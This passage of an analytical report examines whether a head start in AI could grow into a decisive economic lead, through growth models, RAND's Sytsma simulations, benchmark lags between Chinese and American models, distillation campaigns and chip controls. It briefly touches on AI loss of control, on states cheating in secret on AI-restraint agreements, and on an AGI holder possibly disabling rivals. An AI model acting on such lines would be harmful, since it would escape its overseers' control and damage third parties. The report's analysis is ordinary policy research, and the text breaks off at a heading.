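Here s is these tasks' current share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, and any value below 1 means the economy needs at least some of every task. If AI took over a third of the economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work, output would rise by just under 20%. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

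In their simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

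Weak links would limit the leader's gain even if AI were extremely useful. Suppose machines did 95% of tasks without limit and people had to do the other 5%. By the same formula, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. If only the United States made this change, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 55%. But this would be a one-off gain, and other countries could raise their output as much by automating the same tasks.

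Other economic models support Davidson. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a later paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), models how progress in one field speeds up research in others. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and his colleagues say bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

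Both groups accept that economic growth could explode if machines could do all the work. They disagree about how long people will remain essential to some of it, which nobody can measure yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will make some countries far richer than others, as the Industrial Revolution did. It cites an estimate that growth would reach 45% a year if AI could do all human tasks, but mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis.

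The timing matters for Davidson's argument because followers need time to copy the leader. They have decades to do so if growth takes 40 years to become explosive, but may not have long enough if it takes six.

### Davidson's conclusion

Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He doesn't know whether the leading country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, he is unsure whether copying would keep the United States and its allies below 90% of world output.

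## A model of when a head start shrinks and when it grows

A leader could outgrow its followers if its lead compounds faster than copying erodes it. Tobias Sytsma (2026) of RAND modeled both processes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* and calculated how strong each must be for a head start to grow.

Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage depends more on whether the lead is growing than on how large it is. A leader that is 10% ahead and pulling away may qualify, while one that is three times as rich but losing ground does not.

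### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and each can be a country or an alliance. It tracks three gaps between them.

- Technology (x) is how productive each unit of work is, whether a person or an AI does it.
- Deployment (z) is how much labour each bloc has per person once AI workers are included.
- Hardware (h) is how much capacity each bloc has to run AI.

Suppose AI adds the work of three people for every person in the leading bloc and the work of one for every person in the follower. Counting the people themselves, the leader has four units of labour per person and the follower has two, so the leader is ahead in deployment by a factor of two.

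Sytsma measures each gap as a natural logarithm. Zero means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is y = x + z. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the labour per person then has six times the income per person.

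### How the gaps change

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λx | Whether a technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much running more AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
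| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast a lead in deployment fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast a lead in hardware fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

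The expression min(z, h) is the smaller of z and h. A bloc learns only from AI that it runs, so a lead in deployment improves technology only as far as the hardware allows. The term with τ pulls deployment back when it exceeds hardware and is zero otherwise.

The head start lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. With φ, ξ and ψ at the middle of their ranges, a six-month head start would put the leader about 28% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware before any feedback. Its income per person would be about 65% higher.

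The most important coefficient in Sytsma's model is λx, the net effect of two opposing forces. Copying lowers it, and AI that speeds up AI research raises it. If λx is −0.14, half the technology gap disappears in about five years when nothing else affects it. If λx is positive, the gap widens even if the leader learns nothing from use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, treats the two forces separately. There, each bloc's research gets faster as its AI improves, and copying closes a fixed share of the gap every month.

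### With ample hardware

After the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If there is also enough hardware, the first two equations become:

dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

To find out whether the gaps grow, suppose that both change at the same yearly rate, g. Then dx/dt is g × x and dz/dt is g × z, which gives (g − λx) × x = β × z and (g − λz) × z = ρ × x. Multiplying these together and cancelling x × z leaves:

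(g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ

g² − (λx + λz)g + (λxλz − βρ) = 0

This quadratic has two solutions for g. Their sum is λx + λz and their product is λxλz − βρ. The lead shrinks from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, so the sum must be negative and the product positive:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The second condition compares the strength of a feedback loop with the rates at which rivals catch up. More use improves the technology (β), and better technology leads to more use (ρ). RAND calls this loop a flywheel. The lead can grow even if rivals copy the technology and λx is negative, provided β times ρ is greater than the two catch-up rates multiplied together.

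The first condition rules out the case where λx and λz are both positive, because their product could then exceed βρ even though each gap would grow on its own. In the simulations λz is always negative, so the second condition can hold only if λx is negative too.

### With scarce hardware

If hardware is scarce, the leader can run only as much AI as its machines allow. The technology equation then uses h instead of z, and the income gap becomes x + h:

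dx/dt = λx × x + β × h

dh/dt = μ × (x + h) + λh × h

The same steps give (g − λx)(g − λh − μ) = βμ. When λx and λh + μ are both negative, the lead grows if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The feedback now goes through investment. Income buys hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The μ on the right-hand side appears because extra hardware also raises income directly, which pays for more hardware and slows the decay of the hardware lead.

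A chip shortage therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It limits how fast the leader can expand, but it also makes money more important, and the leader has more money.

### Four sets of assumptions

Sytsma gives illustrative settings for four possible futures. The table below is calculated from those settings using the two conditions above. The last column shows how quickly the gap, measured as a logarithm, eventually doubles or halves.

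| Setting | Hardware | Feedback | Catching up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall | Ample | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Halves in about 4 years |
| Flywheel | Ample | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles in about 1 year |
| Flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | Doubles in about 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | Ample | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles in about 5 years |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halves in about 32 years |
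| Intelligence explosion | Ample | 0.01 | −0.01 | Doubles in about 5 years |

In the flywheel setting, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Suppose the leader is 28% ahead in technology and deployment, a gap of 0.25 in each. If the initial rates held for a year, copying would take 0.05 off the technology gap, but learning from use would add 0.225. In the scaling wall setting, λx is −0.25 and β is only 0.05, so with the same lead, copying would take off about 0.06 and learning would add about 0.01.

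Deployment grows much faster than the hardware needed to support it, so hardware would soon limit the feedback loop. The lead still grows after that, but much more slowly.

In the stable gap case, the lead would grow if hardware were ample, but the hardware shortage makes it shrink. It shrinks so slowly that about two-thirds of it would remain after 20 years, which is presumably why Sytsma calls the gap stable. A policy that relieved the shortage, such as building many more data centres in both blocs, could make the lead grow instead.

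In the intelligence explosion setting, λx is 0.1. The product λxλz is negative, so no value of β or ρ can make the lead shrink.

Slower investment delays the growth in incomes but doesn't prevent it. If factories and other capital take years to adjust to better technology, the follower has longer to respond, but whether the gap grows still depends on the same comparisons between feedback and catching up.

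### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Each combination of head start and investment speed (fast or slow) had 500 runs, and each run covered 20 years.

Sytsma recorded which runs reached a hundredfold gap in income per person. If the leader and follower started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to open a gap that large. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates that Britain's income per person was 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is 25 times Mali's today. A hundredfold gap would be four times as large as today's gap between Britain and Mali, and would open up in about a tenth of the time.

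The lead was on course to disappear in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62%, the income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years. The lead also grew in the remaining runs, but by less.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one. But the share in which the lead was shrinking hardly changed, because the conditions don't contain φ, ξ or ψ. In this model, a head start affects how soon a gap becomes extreme, but not whether the gap eventually grows or shrinks.

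Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that the technology lead reinforced itself. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. Flywheel-only runs were rare partly because most flywheels ran into a hardware shortage, after which growth came mainly from investment.

Self-improving technology also produced extreme gaps sooner. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

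### Why these shares are not probabilities

About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, but that doesn't mean such a gap has a 50% chance of occurring. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the draws assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. The lead can shrink only if λx is negative, so at most about 37.5% of runs could have converged, whatever the other coefficients were.

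About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one. Someone who accepted the model's other assumptions but gave a positive λx a 20% chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time.

The upper limit for λx comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who argue that AI able to do all AI research could set off an intelligence explosion without any extra hardware. The report takes software to be doubling its efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 in logarithms, and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. It then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can:

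0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The one-quarter figure matters a lot for the race, but Sytsma chose it for simplicity and cites no measurement of how much rivals would copy.

Using this figure as λx has another problem. The calculation estimates a fixed amount by which the leader's technology would pull away each year, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster and faster. The two rates match only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The model's rate is slower than the calculation's when the gap is smaller than that and faster when it is larger.

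The lower limit on λx comes from estimates of how quickly research knowledge becomes obsolete. It implies that copying alone takes at least about 2.3 years to close half the technology gap. If followers could do this in six months, λx would be about −1.4, far outside the range.

Sytsma acknowledges that no historical evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ. At their midpoints, βρ is 0.25, while the largest λxλz the ranges allow when λx and λz are both negative is 0.108. With ample hardware, the lead would therefore grow at the midpoint values of β and ρ, even if followers caught up as fast as the ranges allow. With scarce hardware, the two sides are almost equal at the midpoints, at about 0.026 and 0.028.

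Leads grew in almost 80% of the simulations, but that figure combines two outcomes that would be very different for a follower. In about 28% of all runs, the lead grew but didn't reach a hundredfold gap, and the leader's income per person after 20 years was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. In the other runs with a growing lead, the gap did reach a hundredfold.

### Growth without a ceiling

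The equations keep their coefficients constant for 20 years, which can produce absurd results. The gaps are logarithms, so when a gap doubles from 1 to 2, the leader goes from 2.7 times the follower's level to 7.4 times. If the gap doubles again to 4, the leader reaches about 55 times the follower's level.

Suppose the leader starts 28% ahead in technology, and ignore everything except λx. If λx is 0.1, the lead grows to about sixfold in 20 years. If λx is 0.2, it reaches about sixfold in ten years and 850,000-fold in 20. If λx is 0.3, the lead after 20 years is a factor with 44 digits. The simulations include values of λx up to 0.5.

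Sytsma recognises that the gap can grow without limit in these equations, and suggests a version in which followers catch up faster the further behind they are. The gap might then become very large but would eventually stop growing. This version seems more realistic, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy.

Progress in AI software may also slow down on its own. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model AI that has taken over all AI research but has no additional compute. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating at first. It would then slow as software approached the limits of what a given amount of hardware can do, which they guess are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They give only about a 20% chance that more than ten years of normal AI progress would happen in a single year.

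Davidson and Houlden's 60% doesn't support the 62.5% of Sytsma's draws with a positive λx, because the two figures measure different things. Software could improve at an accelerating rate in both blocs while copying kept them close together. Davidson and Houlden also describe a burst that ends, while Sytsma's λx stays constant for two decades.

A temporary burst could still produce a large lead. But if λx were positive for two years and then turned negative, the leader would have a first-mover advantage in Sytsma's terms, and the gap would start to close unless the flywheel or hardware investment kept it open.

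### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a lead from becoming extreme. Sytsma reran each case that had reached a hundredfold income gap, but with the follower adopting a new policy when the gap first reached fivefold and keeping it for the rest of the 20 years.

Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In the medium version, this reduces β and μ by 20%, makes hardware shortages more restrictive and subtracts 0.04 from λx. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. This reduces ρ by 20% and β by 10% and makes a lead in deployment fade faster.

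| Policy | Extreme gaps averted with an intelligence explosion | Extreme gaps averted without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on buying hardware, because it weakens several parts of the loop at once, but it does little against an intelligence explosion. Even strong denial subtracts only 0.06 from λx, so a leader that started with 0.3 still has 0.24. In the runs where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of only 1.3 years.

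This result depends heavily on how large an effect Sytsma assumed each policy could have. A follower that found a much better way to copy the leader's models might reduce λx by far more than 0.06. The 92.8% also comes from only about 80 runs, because so few reached an extreme gap without an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence is clearest with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented about 25% of extreme gaps if it began early enough. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. At a fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial tripled its success rate, so force mattered too.

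The simulations also don't test whether the follower could carry out these policies. By the time it acts, the leader has five times the follower's income per person and much more money to spend on getting around restrictions. Denial would be more plausible if the follower's bloc included a supplier that the leader couldn't easily replace, such as ASML.

### Jobs that AI can't do

In the main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so the model has none of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to hold back growth.

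An appendix to the report relaxes this assumption. Sytsma calculates how much effective labour rises, in per cent, when the amount of AI labour rises by 1%:

A^ε/(1 + A^ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

A is AI labour per person, adjusted for productivity, and σ measures how easily AI can replace people. If A is 10 and σ is 2, 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by about 0.76%. Sytsma concludes that human bottlenecks weaken the feedback at first, but this effect disappears as AI comes to dominate the workforce.

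That conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, although their figure measures how easily one task can replace another, which isn't exactly the same quantity. With σ at 0.3, adding 1% more AI in the same example raises effective labour by less than 0.005%, and the benefit keeps falling as more is added. More deployment would then hardly increase the leader's income, and the loop that turns income into hardware would be much weaker.

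### Trade, allies and loss of control

In the model, the two blocs don't trade goods or AI services with each other, and there are no other countries. Sytsma includes imitation in λx and λz but doesn't model the sales that might cause it. The model could represent the German robot industry in Davidson's example only by making the American lead fade faster. It also can't represent the leader losing an ally or an essential foreign supplier.

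If the follower had four times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold gap in income per person would make the leader's total income only 25 times the follower's. The model compares the blocs and doesn't show whether either is getting richer or poorer, so the follower might still be growing quickly. Sytsma doesn't claim that the leader could turn its income into military power.

The model also assumes that both blocs can control their AI. But a leader might slow down for fear of an accident, or a serious failure might destroy much of what it had gained. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later RAND model by Sytsma and Alvin Moon, includes some of these choices. In it, two states decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to keep an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, but not by a state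 that wants above all to reach AGI first. Inspections also become less effective as AGI appears to get closer, because less time remains to punish a state caught cheating.

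## How quickly rivals catch up

In Sytsma's model, a lead rarely becomes extreme if followers copy the leader's technology faster than the leader can pull away. Sytsma had to guess how fast copying would be, but researchers can already measure how far behind today's followers are. They usually express this as a lag, the age of the leader's model that the follower's best model now matches. If a Chinese model released in June does as well as an American one from the previous December, the lag is six months.

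### Counting the months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents slightly less than a month of progress.

Epoch found that the best Chinese model lagged the best American one by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and identified when the best American model last had the same score or a lower one, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

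A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. Someone can therefore make China appear to be catching up by measuring the lag the week after a big Chinese release, or make the opposite case by measuring it the week before. The lag also only shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier.

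The gap between the best two developers is much smaller. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in another Epoch AI dataset, while Google's best model had 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI and Meta was less than four. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so OpenAI may not have been ahead. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice.

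Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is now largely the gap between China and the US. Yet Epoch puts the open-closed gap at only four months for January to May 2026. Part of the difference comes from a more generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate.

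### Why the tests disagree

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked only about two months behind.

CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is:

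p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

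The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-school competition maths (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

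The maths test can't separate the two models because both score near the maximum. The puzzles and PortBench use private questions, so developers can't easily train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. But secrecy is not the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges are public and show the widest gap. DeepSeek left the puzzles, PortBench and the hacking challenges out of its own report.

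Some tests may instead make followers look worse than they are. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It still found them only 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on maths when CAISI didn't use the developer's recommended instructions.

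Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that rivals can seem to have caught up more than such measurements indicate. The day after its release on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months.

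A week after the release, British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on known flaws in Chrome's software; the strongest models did so in 20 on average. According to Chris McGuire in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the assessment found that K3 was probably closer to six months behind on hacking. As thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*, a preliminary Epoch score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

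Percentage gaps between models are even less reliable than gaps measured in months. War on the Rocks cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, compared with 17% in 2023. Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader's rating were 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Those votes reflect how pleasant the answers are to read as well as how capable the model is, and the gap doesn't show when American models reached the level of the best Chinese model.

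In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28%. The two figures come from different scales, and Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests, so the larger figure doesn't show that China suddenly fell further behind.

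### Models that nobody can buy

These comparisons are least reliable when a leader doesn't release its best model. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, but its public flagship until June was the weaker Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested models on writing attacks on Chrome's software, Mythos Preview scored 57%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Someone who compared GLM-5.2 only with Opus 4.8 would have missed more than half of Anthropic's lead on this test.

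Epoch can include a model only if it has enough public results. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs often hold strong models back for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so it adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it roughly nine months. The adjustment is a personal estimate, and it could easily be too small when a company is holding back an unusually good model.

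### How a lead leaks

The simplest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and Google's rivals have used it ever since. The leading American labs have become much more secretive, but DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish ways to save computing power, which the American labs can use too.

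Knowing that something works helps rivals, even if no paper explains how to do it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. It had to find its own way of training such a model, but it already knew that such models could work.

There are limits to how much time this saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could copy what worked, they wouldn't need so many experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to make progress.

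People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including what they learned from failures, which hardly anyone publishes. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for first place. California, where most of the American labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Movement of staff probably matters more between American firms than between countries. But more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and more of them are staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

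A rival that stole a model's weights would catch up to that model immediately. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer in about two and a half days. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and wouldn't automatically learn how to build the next one. Stealing one of today's models would therefore be a one-off gain, but a stolen AGI might be able to work out how to build its own successor.

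### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gives a follower some of what it would gain by stealing a rival's model, but only requires the ability to query it. CNAS (2026) notes that developers also use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The practice is disputed when a company distils a rival's model without permission.

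In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. Toner (2026), who researches AI policy, told a Senate committee that the three had used over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax began targeting it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

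The reported campaigns then got bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. ChinaTalk describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges, also attributed to Alibaba and disclosed in September, that targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Better detection might account for some of the growth. These are also accusations from a competitor, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

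Copying on this scale is cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February report produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost $1.6 million, a small fraction of a training bill of a billion dollars or more. But a large model learns from trillions of tokens, so distillation can't replace most of its training. It is more useful near the end of training, when a developer teaches the model specific skills.

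This is one reason experts disagree about how much distillation has helped. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model a good start but doesn't think they are the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects.

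The most specific estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, comes from IFP, an American think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, IFP thinks this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures. This match doesn't justify much confidence in the estimate, because evidence on the value of distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments DeepSeek published with R1. ChinaTalk thinks that without help from American progress, Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind.

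American labs have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI had testers try to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

Customers still have to see the model's answers. If Claude edits a file and runs a test on a developer's computer, the developer can record every action, and a rival can train on those records without knowing the reasoning behind them. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. To prevent such training completely, a lab would have to restrict who can use its models.

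### What slows followers down

American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, but they could still rent chips abroad. McGuire notes that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this loophole. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

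*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. This could lengthen its average lag even if its new models were as close to the frontier as before. For example, a lab whose models are always six months behind at release is nine months behind on average if it releases one every six months, because each model ages until the next one arrives. If it releases one a year, it is 12 months behind on average.

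Like Moonshot, Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. DeepSeek is trying to avoid the problem by moving to Huawei's chips. If it succeeds, the controls will have slowed China for a few years but also helped Huawei compete with Nvidia.

Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. The company benefits from anything that holds back Chinese rivals, but something besides chips probably does explain why the capability gap is small when the hardware gap is large.

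If IFP's scaling is right, chip controls also have diminishing returns. A 16-fold advantage in computing power would give the United States a 13-month lead, or a little over three months per doubling. To add another 13 months, it would need 256 times as much computing power as China.

Money is a further obstacle. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million. Investors can make up some of the difference, and following is cheaper than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, two points lower. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and neither figure includes the computing power used for research, but the saving is probably large.

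### Pioneers in other industries

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, identified three ways a company that enters a market first can keep its lead. It can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, take scarce resources before others get to them, or win customers who would find it costly to switch.

Followers can learn from the pioneer's research without paying for it, wait to see what customers want, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research that found imitating a patented innovation cost, on average, about 65% as much as developing it.

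In AI, technology leaks quickly and customers can switch fairly easily, so control of scarce resources looks like the most promising of the three advantages. A company that reserves most of the available chips and electricity makes it harder for others to train or serve a rival model, even if they know how to build one.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using reports from the time to identify pioneers. Earlier research had found that pioneers usually did well, but it often left out failed companies and relied on survivors' accounts of who had been first. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of pioneers failed and only 11% were still market leaders. Pioneers' average market share was 10%. The companies that led their markets early on did much better in the long run, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

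Ampex, for example, sold the first successful video recorders in 1956, mostly to broadcasters, for about $50,000 each. Japanese companies spent years learning to make a recorder that families could afford, and took the much larger home market.

These results are a good reason to doubt that the first company to sell AGI would still dominate the market decades later. They are less useful for judging whether that company could do something irreversible in its first year. Ampex had plenty of time to use its lead, but it couldn't use its video recorders to design better ones or to disable a competitor's factory, as a company with AGI might.

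### Six months after the first AGI

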